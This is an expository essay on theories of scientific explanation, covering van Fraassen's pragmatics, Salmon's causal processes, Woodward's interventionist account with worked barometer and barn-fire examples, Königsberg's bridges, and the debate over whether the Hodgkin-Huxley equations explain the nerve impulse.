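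So people who have no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question about the stars. Cani accepts that astral influence can be a relevance relation where an astrological theory is part of accepted knowledge. On van Fraassen's theory, the astrologers' answer is also true. "Because" indicates only that a reason is of the kind requested, so a court astrologer who reported the planets correctly would have given a true answer when asked why the king died. A modern historian can refuse to call it an explanation, but only by the standards of her own time. The correctness of an explanation would then change with opinion, which Hempel and Oppenheim had tried to prevent.

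### An ideal text that nobody can consult

Salmon hoped to meet the need for objective relevance with Railton's ideal explanatory text, the complete account of why an event occurred. The text would contain everything objectively relevant, and the audience's interests would determine only which parts a speaker mentions. Lloyd and Anderson argue that this combination would match van Fraassen's account on which requests for explanation people should accept, what explanations they should give, and how they should evaluate them.

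They argue that nobody can look anything up in the ideal text. To decide whether smoking belongs in the text about a case of lung cancer, people have to consult the medical theories they accept, and van Fraassen would tell them to do the same. Railton himself admits that people often can't say how much information about the ideal text an explanation gives, because they don't know the whole text.

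Lloyd and Anderson allow one difference between the realist and the constructive empiricist. The realist can ask why a particular explanation is scientifically correct, and answer that it agrees with the ideal text. The constructive empiricist rejects this question, as she rejects the demand to explain why nature has regularities at all, and she regards the ideal text as useless metaphysics.

The equivalence holds only for advice, because an explanation that follows the best accepted theories can still be false. A doctor told to treat the disease the patient has will write the same prescriptions as a doctor told to treat the disease that accepted medicine indicates, but the patient may have a different disease. A realist can likewise say that the court astrologer was wrong about why the king died, however well he followed the best theories of his time. This would not trouble Lloyd and Anderson,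 because they claim only that nobody can refute constructive empiricism by pointing to the practice of explanation, and that philosophers should argue about objectivity directly.

Cani separates the issues in another way, arguing that someone can accept the pragmatic account and still be a realist. Ernest Rutherford explained how atoms scatter alpha and beta particles by describing the atom's structure. Peter Achinstein, another defender of a pragmatic account, pointed out that this explanation succeeded partly because physicists already believed that such explanations should come from the microscopic structure of matter. Context helped make Rutherford's answer good, but a realist can still take what he said about atoms literally. If so, the dilemma threatens van Fraassen's combination of views, not the pragmatic account as such. Cani also thinks that scientists should decide what is relevant,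 and that Kitcher and Salmon were wrong to want philosophers to decide it in advance.

### When the theory is not in dispute

Scientists sometimes agree that a model is true and still disagree about whether it explains a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that van Fraassen's appeal to accepted science gives them no guidance, because both sides accept the same science.

Buoyancy is a small example of something philosophers disagree about. Water pushes up on a submerged ten-centimetre cube with a force of 9.8 newtons, which is also the weight of the litre of water the cube displaces. By Archimedes' principle, the push always equals the weight of the displaced fluid. The disagreement is over whether that weight explains the push or merely equals it.

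Physicists can derive the principle in two ways. In the first, the water pressure is about 980 pascals greater at the bottom of the cube than at the top, and the cube's face has an area of a hundredth of a square metre:

980 × 0.01 = 9.8 newtons.

Here the weight of the displaced water appears only because the density of water, the strength of gravity and the cube's volume happen to multiply to give it. The second derivation uses that weight as a single quantity from the start. When the cube rises a little, a litre of water sinks to take its place. The sinking water gives up 9.8 joules of energy for every metre the cube rises, which amounts to an upward push of 9.8 newtons.

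Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, reports that the philosopher Marc Lange thinks the second derivation settles the matter. For Lange, the weight of the displaced water explains the push wherever the principle applies, because that weight appears as a unit in at least one explanation of the principle. Wayne denies that theory alone can settle which derivations explain. The weight of the water is scientifically relevant by anyone's standards, so it passes van Fraassen's test whether or not it explains anything.

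The encyclopedia also includes a possible reply for van Fraassen. There may be no defensible theory of explanation that substantially limits relevance, and if so, it is no criticism of his theory that it doesn't either. That defence is reasonable as long as the alternatives fail, but it makes the pragmatic account a last resort. It also gives no reason to stop looking for a limit, and causal theories of explanation are an attempt to find one.

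### Useful to people or dependent on them

James Woodward's theory of explanation is pragmatic in the sense that it ties explanation to human goals. He connects explanation with information that people could use to manipulate and control things. But in his theory, what explains what does not depend on anyone's psychology or context. For example, whether turning a tap would stop the water does not depend on whether anyone is interested in stopping it.

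Research on what people find explanatory does not make explanation depend on psychology either. The encyclopedia cites an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that cite relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. In another, by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng, people preferred to describe a cause C of an effect E at the level that gives the largest value of

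P(E | C) − P(E | not-C).

People in these experiments seem to respond to patterns that exist independently of them. Hempel and Salmon hoped to describe such patterns in their theories, so a defender of an objective account can welcome the findings.

An objective theory of explanation can also allow people to choose their questions. Someone may ask why Kennedy died on 22 November rather than on another day, and the answer is that he rode through Dallas that day and a gunman shot him. A surgeon may ask why he died rather than survived the shooting, and will want to know about the wound to his head. Their interests determine which contrast they ask about, but once they have chosen it, those interests don't affect which facts answer the question.

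A person's interests can harmlessly decide whether she asks for a cause or a purpose, as long as causes and purposes would be explanatory whoever asked. An objective theory of explanation is in trouble, however, if choosing a relevance relation is what makes it explanatory. Two people could then ask about the same death, with the same alternatives in mind, and the stars would explain it for one of them and not for the other. Van Fraassen makes this problem hard to see because he builds the relevance relation into the question. He can therefore agree that fixing the question fixes the answer, but on his account it also fixes what counts as explanatory.

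Wayne's view lies between these positions. He rejects van Fraassen's "extreme contextualism", but holds that whether an argument is explanatory can depend on how well it serves a scientific community's other goals, such as prediction, intervention or understanding. Two groups of physicists could then share a theory and legitimately disagree about what it explains. This again links usefulness to context, but only a discipline's goals count, not a listener's whims. Wayne's opponents include the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who argues that the aim of explaining rarely if ever coincides with the other aims of science.

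### Many relations without contextualism

Perhaps there are several genuine relevance relations, and context does not choose among them. *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2018) defends this view, which is pluralist about relevance relations and invariantist because it denies context any substantial role in fixing what is a genuine explanation. On this view, every explanation is of a contrast, and contrasts come in types. If the type of contrast determines the kind of answer, little depends on the speaker's interests.

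The article illustrates this with an old dispute between natural theologians and defenders of natural selection about the structure of honeycombs. The cells are hexagonal, and a comb of square cells with the same floor area would need about 7 per cent more wall. Why hexagons need less wall than squares is a question about shapes, and geometry answers it. Asking why bees came to build hexagons rather than squares contrasts possible histories, so the answer must explain how the bees' building behaviour arose. A theologian and a Darwinian can agree about the geometry and still give rival answers to the historical question, and at most one of those answers is right, regardless of the audience.

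On this approach, an astrologer can't make the stars explanatory just by announcing an interest in them. The contrast between Kennedy's dying on one day and on another is a contrast between possible events, and if contrasts of that type must be explained by causes, a report of the sun's position doesn't explain it. The Danube example is even easier to reject, since no type of contrast can be explained by a relation that somebody has made up by listing a single pair.

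Pluralists still need an account of the types of explanatory relation. "Why is the tower so high, and not lower?" seems to contain one contrast, yet people can answer it with a cause or a purpose. A pluralist has to find two contrasts in those words, or show that the purpose explains only through the builder's intentions, as Kitcher and Salmon thought. She also has to say why causes, purposes and theorems count as genuine explanatory relations and astral influence does not. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the idea that context selects a relevance relation, as the pluralist would wish. But it also argues against the idea that the truth of an explanation depends on a contrast supplied by context. If that is right, a pluralist has to locate her contrasts in the facts to be explained, not in what the speaker has in mind.

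## The barometer, the storm and causal networks

When the reading on a barometer drops, a storm often follows. A sailor can use the barometer to predict the storm, but nobody thinks the low reading explains it, because falling air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits the example to Richard Jeffrey. The reading makes the storm highly probable, and meteorologists accept the connection between the two, so it isn't obvious why Hempel's account, which is based on expectability, or van Fraassen's, which is based on accepted science, should reject the reading as an explanation.

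One way to rule out the low barometer reading as an explanation of the storm is to say that explaining an event means placing it in a network of causes. The reading and the storm both belong to that network, but no causal path leads from one to the other. Anyone who takes this view has to specify what the network consists of and which parts of it explain the event.

### Salmon's processes and interactions

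Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, points out that Salmon summed up his causal theory by replacing two of Hempel's words. Hempel wrote that explanations show *that* phenomena fit into a *nomic* nexus, or network of laws. Salmon wanted them to show *how* phenomena fit into a *causal* nexus.

Salmon's network consists of processes and the interactions between them. A process is anything that follows a continuous path through space and time, such as a flying baseball. It is a causal process if it can transmit a mark. If a pitcher scuffs the ball with sandpaper, the scuff is still there when the ball reaches the batter. A spot of laser light moving across a wall is also a process, but it can't transmit a mark. If someone holds a filter in front of one part of the wall, the spot dims there and is bright again just beyond. If the wall is far enough away and the laser turns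 quickly enough, the spot can move faster than light. This doesn't violate relativity, because the spot carries no influence from one part of the wall to the next.

A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both undergo lasting changes. Two cars that collide keep their dents, whereas two beams of light that cross continue unchanged. On Salmon's causal-mechanical model, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. To explain why the event has a certain character, we also describe the processes inside it. The model easily accounts for the barometer, since the processes behind the reading and the storm both lead back to the atmosphere.

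Van Fraassen objected that many good explanations don't trace processes. In quantum mechanics, electrons have no continuous paths to trace. He also cited a case that Salmon himself had used. Physicists worked out the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance, by watching small particles jiggle in a fluid. They also measured how many electron charges it takes to deposit a mole of certain metals by electrolysis. The two numbers are equal, and atomic theory explains why. But no process connects the particles in one laboratory with the metal in another, and the two experiments need not share an earlier cause.

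Van Fraassen also doubted that the distinction between causal processes and mere appearances was objective. A rocket may travel for a while without meeting anything, so it carries no mark during that time. To count its flight as a causal process, Salmon has to say that it would have carried a mark if something had struck it. Van Fraassen thought the truth of such claims depends on what the speaker holds fixed.

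### The net and the salient factors

Van Fraassen still accepted that science describes the world as a net of connected events. He suggested that anyone interested in explanation could define the causal net as whatever structure of relations science describes, and leave it to others to say what those relations are. Explaining an event would then mean pointing out the salient factors in the part of the net that leads up to it.

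His example is the extinction of the Irish elk. Slightly faster legs, broader hooves or a different distribution of food might have saved the species, so all of these belong to the net. Biologists cite the huge antlers, which sexual selection favoured in males but which hindered them in their habitat. The other factors were just as real, but they don't stand out to people who ask why the elk died out.

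The definition avoids Salmon's difficulties by specifying very little. Like his appeal to scientific relevance, it is too broad, since science also describes a relation between barometer readings and storms. Van Fraassen speaks of lines "leading up to" the event, but the definition doesn't specify which lines do. He can leave that to the accepted theory or the context, but a philosopher who wants to know why the line runs to the storm from the pressure and not from the barometer needs a further account.

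### Blue chalk on the cue ball

Hitchcock's objection to Salmon's model applies even where tracing processes is easy. A pool player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, leaving a spot of blue chalk on it. The cue ball rolls into the eight ball and knocks it into the corner pocket. Salmon's explanation consists of the stick striking the cue ball, the cue ball rolling, the collision, and the eight ball rolling. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the cue ball's momentum mattered and the blue spot didn't. The cue ball got both from the stick and carried both to the collision, so both count as transmitted marks.

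The same problem affects the example Salmon used against Hempel. When John Jones swallows his wife's birth control pills, they dissolve and enter his blood through many causal processes and interactions. Salmon's model provides no reason to exclude these from the explanation of why he doesn't become pregnant. Hitchcock concludes that relevance holds between properties, such as the momentum of one ball and the final position of another, and not between stretches of space and time.

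Salmon (1994) rebuilt the theory in response to other critics, defining a causal process as one that transmits a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. But a rolling ball transmits several conserved quantities, and the definition doesn't identify which one matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and proposed that an explanation needs both connecting processes and statistical relevance. He didn't develop the proposal in any detail.

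Complex systems make the problem worse. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and nobody can trace them all as the gas expands into a larger container. According to the encyclopedia, even a full record of their paths would leave out a relevant fact, that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same final pressure. To learn that, we need to know what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock made the same point about the pool table, where the eight ball would have gone in even if the cue ball had been clean.

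### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

Causal graphs provide a way to make such claims precise. The points of a graph stand for variables, meaning quantities or conditions that can take different values, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph for the storm has two arrows:

barometer ← pressure → storm

Suppose that the pressure falls on 30 per cent of days and that the barometer tracks it perfectly. A storm follows with probability 0.8 if the pressure falls and 0.1 if it doesn't. (The figures are invented.) Overall, then,

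P(storm) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

A sailor who sees a low reading learns that the pressure has fallen, so for her the probability of a storm is 0.8. Now suppose that a child holds the needle down with a finger. The reading is low, but it no longer depends on the pressure, which still falls on only 30 per cent of days. If we write "do(low)" for a reading that someone has forced, then

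P(storm | low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

Forcing the needle up also gives 0.31. The reading is excellent evidence about the storm, but changing it makes no difference to the storm.

The child's finger is an intervention, which is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. On the graph, an intervention removes the arrows that lead into the variable and leaves the rest alone. Carrying the barometer up a mountain would also lower the reading, but it wouldn't be an intervention on the reading, because storms may be more common up there and the move could change the chance of a storm independently of the reading. The standard example of an intervention is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets a drug, so neither the patients' health nor their doctors' hopes can influence who takes it.

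### What correlations leave open

Philosophers first tried to get the same results from probabilities alone. Hans Reichenbach, in a book published in 1956, relied on screening off, the relation by which Janet's department made her sex irrelevant to her rejection. Pressure screens off the barometer in the same way. Once we know that the pressure has fallen, the reading tells us nothing more about the storm:

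P(storm | pressure falls and reading is low) = P(storm | pressure falls) = 0.8.

Reichenbach proposed that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens off each from the other.

One weakness of this method is that it cannot distinguish the pressure from the reading if the barometer is perfect. The reading is then low on exactly the days when the pressure falls, so it screens off the pressure from the storm just as well as the pressure screens off the reading. The method can distinguish them only if the barometer sometimes fails. If it is wrong on one day in ten, whatever the weather, a storm follows a low reading with a probability of about 0.66, and learning that the pressure has fallen raises this to 0.8. If we already know the pressure, learning the reading still does not change the probability of a storm.

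Even with an imperfect barometer, several graphs fit the same probabilities. Pressure would still screen off the reading from the storm if low readings caused falls in pressure and these caused storms, or if storms caused falls in pressure and these caused low readings. With a perfect barometer, all three graphs can yield exactly the same figures: the pressure falls and a storm comes on 24 per cent of days, the pressure falls without a storm on 6 per cent, a storm comes without a fall on 7 per cent, and neither happens on 63 per cent. The graph that starts with the storm needs odd-looking numbers to achieve this, such as a probability of about 0.77 that a storm lowers the pressure, but the records do not rule them out.

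Interventions separate the three graphs:

| Graph | Storm after forcing a low reading | Storm after forcing the pressure down |
|---|---|---|
| barometer ← pressure → storm | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| barometer → pressure → storm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| storm → pressure → barometer | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Meteorologists don't need the table, because everyone already knows that barometers don't cause the weather. In less familiar cases, such as a study of diet and disease, researchers may have only the correlations. Information about timing can help, and Reichenbach's definition required causes to come before their effects. This requirement rules out the graph in which the storm comes first, but it assumes the direction of causation rather than explaining it. The underdetermination also counts against Salmon's last proposal. He hoped that tracing processes would supply what the statistics lack, but tracing a process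 doesn't show which of its properties matter.

### Woodward's what-if questions

James Woodward bases his account of explanation on interventions, linking explanation to what people could use to change things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. To explain the value of E, we need the actual value of C and a generalisation, E = f(C), that holds under at least some interventions. The value of E must follow from these. This resembles Hempel's model, but Woodward also requires the generalisation to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", by showing how E would have differed if someone had changed C.

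With this additional condition, the flagpole explanation runs only from the pole's height to the shadow's length. The equation s = h / tan θ correctly implies that cutting the 12-metre pole in half will shrink the shadow from 17.1 metres to about 8.6. A surveyor can still rearrange it as h = s × tan θ to infer the height from the shadow. But if someone shortens the shadow to 8.6 metres by washing out its outer half with a floodlight, the rearranged equation gives a height of 6 metres, although the pole is still 12 metres tall. The rearranged equation is therefore sound for inferring the height from an undisturbed shadow, but not for predicting what happens to the pole when someone changes the shadow.

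The same condition excludes the blue chalk and John Jones's pills, because wiping off the chalk or withholding the pills would not have changed the outcome. It allows the mayor's syphilis as an explanation, because treating it in time would have lowered his chance of paresis to zero, however small that chance had been.

Woodward doesn't require an explanation to cite a law. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone has stretched it, but only until it breaks. That generalisation holds over too narrow a range to be a law of nature, yet within that range it correctly describes what would happen if someone stretched the spring further, so it can explain why the spring pulls as hard as it does. Similarly, the cave-man who spilt the ink doesn't need fluid mechanics to know that the bottle would have stayed upright if his knee had missed the table.

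His explanation is shallow, but it is an explanation in its own right. For Woodward, an explanation is deeper the more what-if questions it answers about the event. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling stone from the time it has been falling. With Newton's theory we can also work out how the speed would differ if the earth had half its mass or the stone fell from far out in space, so the theory explains the fall more deeply. An explanation doesn't become deeper just by covering more kinds of case. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law gives a statement that applies to both stones and gases, but it explains no more about the pressure of a gas than Boyle's law does alone. Hempel and Railton had measured everyday explanations against a complete one. On Woodward's account, an explanation can be correct while answering only a few questions, so its incompleteness is a matter of degree.

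Interventions also meet van Fraassen's demand that someone specify what to hold fixed. In his fuse example, the speaker who expected no explosion reasoned backwards from Tom's lighting the fuse to the precautions he must have taken first. An intervention that only makes Tom light the fuse leaves it connected, so the barrel explodes. Other conditionals don't specify an intervention. Van Fraassen cites Quine's question whether Verdi and Bizet, if they had been compatriots, would have been French or Italian. Making Verdi French and making Bizet Italian are different changes, so the question has no answer until someone chooses between them.

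### Why one barn burned

Many why-questions contain a contrast, and causal theories need a rule for answering them. David Lewis suggested that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part if he had gone to Oxford. But if Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, although it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne.

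Peter Lipton's difference condition avoids this. To explain why P rather than Q, we have to cite a cause of P and point out that nothing corresponding occurred in the actual history of not-Q. Monash's invitation qualifies only if no similar invitation came from Oxford. The philosopher Dennis Temple had argued that no such rule is necessary, since "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that the conjunction is harder to explain, because it requires a full account of why P happened and another of why Q didn't, when the questioner wants only the difference between P and not-Q.

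In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) adapts the condition for artificial intelligence. One of his examples is a program that labels a picture as a crow. If a user asks why it chose crow rather than magpie, citing the beak and feathers doesn't help, because magpies have those too. Miller states his version using structural causal models, which add equations to the arrows of a causal graph. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that calculates its value from other variables.

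A barn fire, which Miller takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, makes a small example. Let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then we can write

fire = cigarette × oxygen × dry hay × (1 − sprinklers),

so that a barn burns if someone drops a lit cigarette, there is oxygen, the hay is dry and there are no sprinklers. Compare three barns:

| Barn | Cigarette | Oxygen | Dry hay | Sprinklers | Fire |
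|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that burned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Across the road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If someone asks why the first barn burned and the one next door didn't, the answer is the cigarette. If they ask why it burned and the barn across the road didn't, the answer is that the first barn had no sprinklers. Oxygen was also a cause of the fire, but it isn't part of either answer.

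Miller distinguishes questions like these, which compare two things that actually happened, from questions that compare what happened with an alternative that didn't. "Why did the barn burn rather than stay standing?" is the second kind, and the equation doesn't single out one answer to it. The barn would have survived if the cigarette, the oxygen or the dry hay had been missing, or if there had been sprinklers. According to Hesslow, people pick the cigarette because they tacitly compare the barn with normal barns, which have oxygen and dry hay but no sprinklers.

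### What van Fraassen keeps

Much of van Fraassen's theory survives in this account. People still choose the contrast, and their sense of what is normal still affects which cause they mention, but they don't choose the relevance relation. An answer has to cite something that would have made a difference to the contrast under an intervention, and whether it would have doesn't depend on who is asking. The sun's position on the day Kennedy died fails this test, because nobody thinks moving the sun would have stopped the gunman.

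Van Fraassen had argued that the town planner's and the carriage-builder's explanations of a road death cannot be combined. A structural model can include both. Let the variables again be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose that

crash = shrubbery × bad brakes.

The planner is right that clearing the shrubbery prevents the crash even with bad brakes, and the carriage-builder is right that mending the brakes prevents it even with the shrubbery in place. Both claims follow from one equation, which covers every combination of the two variables. The claims are compatible even though no one can make both variations in a single experiment. The experts' interests determine which part of the equation they mention.

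Van Fraassen could still deny that science implies anything about what would have happened, since he held that such claims depend on context and scientific statements don't. But he made an exception for conditionals whose "if" clause, together with an accepted theory, implies the rest. These have the same truth value in every context, though he thought they were useless for explanation. Claims about interventions come close to this exception, because the graph and the description of the intervention leave nothing for the speaker to fill in. Yet they are useful for explanation. A constructive empiricist could therefore use them relative to a theory she accepts.

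### Choosing the variables

Causal networks assume that someone has already chosen the variables, and a bad choice can spoil the method. Suppose a doctor's graph has an arrow from "number of pills taken" to "headache". Raising the number from one to two has no definite effect, because the effect depends on whether the extra pill is aspirin or a vitamin. No experiment on the number of pills can fix this, so the doctor has to replace the variable.

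It is also unclear how detailed the variables should be. Elliott Sober argued that the particular carcinogens in tobacco smoke explain lung cancer better than smoking does. The encyclopedia counters that each carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases, while smoking makes a difference to all or most of them, which is why doctors tell people to stop smoking. Woodward's own standard may favour Sober's view. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that a description in terms of the smallest parts always answers more what-if questions, so on Woodward's account it should always explain better. A list of 6 × 10²³ molecular paths would then explain a gas's behaviour better than the gas laws do.

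Woodward has replied that a coarse variable can screen off the finer ones. If we know a gas's temperature and volume, learning more about its molecules adds almost nothing to what we know about its pressure, so an explanation of the pressure can leave them out. This works well for gases, where physicists found the right coarse variables long ago, but it doesn't explain how to find them in a new system. Researchers who try to group a neural network's weights into meaningful parts have this problem, though none of these philosophers discusses the case.

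### Causes defined by causes

Woodward defines a cause by what happens under interventions. An intervention is a change that affects other variables only through the one it targets, and "affects" is a causal word, so only someone who already understands causation can understand the definition. Hempel would have rejected it because he wanted to define law, cause, "would have" and related notions in terms that don't rely on any of them.

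A defender can admit this and deny that it does any harm. To find out whether the barometer affects the storm, the experimenter has to know that moving the needle with her finger changes the reading and can affect the weather only through that change. This is causal knowledge, but it isn't what she is trying to find out, so she can use it in the test without assuming the answer. Scientists do the same in controlled trials. The definition fails only as a reduction of causation to something else. That failure is serious for an empiricist who thinks that causal claims need such a reduction before science can use them.

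Other critics ask what makes claims about interventions true, and have suggested powers in things, or laws. Woodward replies that an ordinary scientific explanation is enough. If someone asks why a bottle would fall if we dropped it, we can cite Newton's theory of gravity, and he sees no need for a further metaphysical account.

### The bridges of Königsberg

In the eighteenth century, Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that no such walk existed. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she uses one bridge to enter it and another to leave. So every area except the ones where she starts and finishes must have an even number of bridges, which means that at most two areas can have an odd number. In Königsberg all four did, since one area had five bridges and the others had three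 each.

This explains why nobody ever managed the walk, apparently without citing causes. The walkers' routes, their speed and the materials of the bridges make no difference. Yet we can use the explanation to answer what-if questions. If someone demolished any one of the seven bridges, the two areas it joined would each have an even number of bridges. Only two areas would then have an odd number, so the walk would be possible. Woodward accepts that people can intervene on the bridges, but he distinguishes the case from causal explanation because the link between the arrangement of the bridges and whether the walk is possible is mathematical.

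He recognises another kind of non-causal explanation, in which nobody could intervene on the explaining fact. Given some natural assumptions, planets can have stable orbits in three-dimensional space but not in a space with more dimensions. The number of dimensions seems to explain why stable orbits are possible, but no one can change it.

Michael Strevens disagrees about the bridges. He holds that all such explanations are causal and that the mathematics only represents facts about causes, in this case the limits that the city's layout places on any walker's movements. That is plausible for bridges, which physically constrain where people go. It is less plausible when the objects don't seem to direct any causal process, as in Marc Lange's example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three.

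If these explanations are not causal, Woodward's what-if questions may still apply to them, but his test for direction does not. We could change the shadow and watch the pole stay the same, which would show that the pole explains the shadow. We cannot run the same test in Königsberg, because no one can make the walk possible without changing the bridges. Still, the arrangement of the bridges explains why the walk is impossible, and hardly anyone would say the reverse.

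## The nerve impulse, the microprocessor and mechanisms

A causal graph can link a light switch to a lamp with an arrow and leave out the wires between them. The arrow is enough to predict what happens when someone flips the switch. Many philosophers of biology think an explanation should also describe the wires. For a living thing, that means describing its parts, what they do and how they fit together. Much of the debate has been about the nerve impulse, because Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley found equations for it before anyone had identified the parts responsible.

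### The equations of 1952

A nerve fibre at rest keeps a voltage of 60 to 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) across its membrane, negative on the inside. During an impulse, or action potential, the membrane briefly lets sodium ions in and then potassium ions out. The voltage swings to about +35 millivolts and back within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, treated the membrane of the squid's giant nerve fibre as an electrical circuit. The current across it is

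I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

where V is the voltage, measured from its resting value, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance, meaning how easily those ions cross, multiplied by the difference between the voltage and the value at which they would stop flowing. The constants g_K and g_Na are maximum conductances. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the maximum is available at a given moment.

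Each of these variables follows a simple rule. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. At rest and at 6.3°C, α is about 0.058 and β is 0.125 per millisecond, so n settles at 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.125) ≈ 0.32. The potassium conductance is then 0.32⁴, or about 1 per cent of its maximum. If the inside suddenly becomes 100 millivolts more positive, α rises to about 0.90 and β falls to about 0.036. Now n climbs towards 0.96 and the conductance towards about 85 per cent.

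Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it reproduces how the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. They thought a fifth or sixth power might fit better, but not by enough to justify the extra complication.

They fitted α and β to records from voltage-clamp experiments, in which an electronic circuit holds the voltage at a value the experimenter chooses. In an undisturbed fibre, the voltage and the conductances affect each other. The clamp stops the conductances from changing the voltage, so it works as an intervention on the voltage.

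Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated how an unclamped fibre would behave, without adjusting the equations any further. To find the speed of the impulse, they had to guess it and work through the equations by hand. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage ran off towards infinity, and if it was right, the voltage returned to rest. This gave them a constant K of 10,470 per second. For a fibre with radius a = 0.0238 cm, internal resistivity R = 35.4 ohm-cm and C = 10⁻⁶ farads per square centimetre,

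speed = √(Ka / 2RC) ≈ 1,880 cm per second, or 18.8 metres per second.

Hodgkin and Huxley measured 21.2 metres per second in the same fibre, so the calculated speed was about 11 per cent too low. The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse, and the right length for the period afterwards in which the fibre cannot fire again. But they made the peak too sharp and the exchange of potassium too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain the second error.

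### Did the equations explain the impulse?

In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, the philosopher Carl Craver denies that the model's equations explain the nerve impulse, although he calls the model "an apparent dream case of covering-law explanation in biology". The model contains laws of physics and chemistry that, together with suitable conditions, imply the features of the impulse.

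He gives his reasons in an earlier paper. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, compares the equations with Balmer's formula for the visible colours of hydrogen:

wavelength = 3645.6 × k² / (k² − 4) ångströms.

Putting k = 3 into Balmer's formula gives about 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but the formula contains nothing about atoms to explain the line. Craver thinks the variables n, m and h in Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse have the same limitation. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four charged particles had all moved into position, with n as the proportion of particles in position. But they warned that very different equations would probably have fitted the data as well. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that a lookup table could have replaced this part of the model.

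Craver also points out that anyone can rearrange an equation to put a different variable on the left, as with the pendulum. The equations therefore explain nothing until someone specifies which variables are causes.

The parts of the mechanism were identified later. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the research, none of the 1952 papers mentions ion channels, the protein pores that let the ions through. Craver reports that between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's yearly meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that the word implied nothing about mechanism. Biochemists have since isolated the channels and learned much about how they open and close.

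By contrast, Weber (2008), in *Where Neuroscience Meets Physics*, argues that the model explains even though its makers fitted it to data and had false ideas about the mechanism. It meets two of Woodward's criteria. Its generalisations are invariant, meaning they hold under a range of interventions. For instance, if an experimenter removes enough sodium from the fluid outside the fibre, the sodium current reverses, as the equations imply. The model is also modular, meaning that someone can change one part without changing the others. Hodgkin and Huxley relied on this when they replaced the sodium in sea water with choline to study the potassium current by itself. Weber adds that the explanatory force comes, in a sense, from physics, since biologists are applying physical laws to a biological system.

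Hodgkin and Huxley's own words support both sides. In a passage that Craver quotes, they call their equations no more than "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". In the next paragraph, which he leaves out, they write that permeability changes of this kind "are a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had fitted. Pence (2017) argues in *Potential Controversies* that Craver misreads them, and that the model is both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

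The two statements are compatible because they address different questions. One is why the voltage rises and falls as it does during an impulse. The changes in conductance explain this, and the clamp experiments had already shown that conductance depends on voltage, so the equations had a causal interpretation. The other is why the conductances change with voltage, and for this Hodgkin and Huxley had only a fitted curve. Craver is right about the conductances, but he goes too far when he says that the equations do not explain the action potential. He nearly concedes that they do when he allows that they carry "considerable explanatory weight" once someone adds a diagram of the circuit and an account of the membrane.

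Weber's claim about physics needs a similar limit. Ohm's law relates the potassium current to the potassium conductance in any circuit, but Hodgkin and Huxley had to get the values of α and β from experiments on squid because they couldn't derive them from any law of physics.

### Mechanisms, sketches and levels

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver gave the best-known definition of a mechanism. They defined it as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change from beginning to end. In the nerve impulse, the entities include the membrane, the channels and the ions, and the activities include opening, closing and diffusing. A mechanistic explanation describes these entities and activities and shows how they produce the phenomenon together.

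The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a description contains more than a causal graph, which leaves out where things are, their shape and what happens between cause and effect. A clinical trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how. For the same reason, mechanists consider laws less important than Hempel did. They doubt that biology has many laws, and they think that a law about impulses would itself have to be explained by the parts of the nerve.

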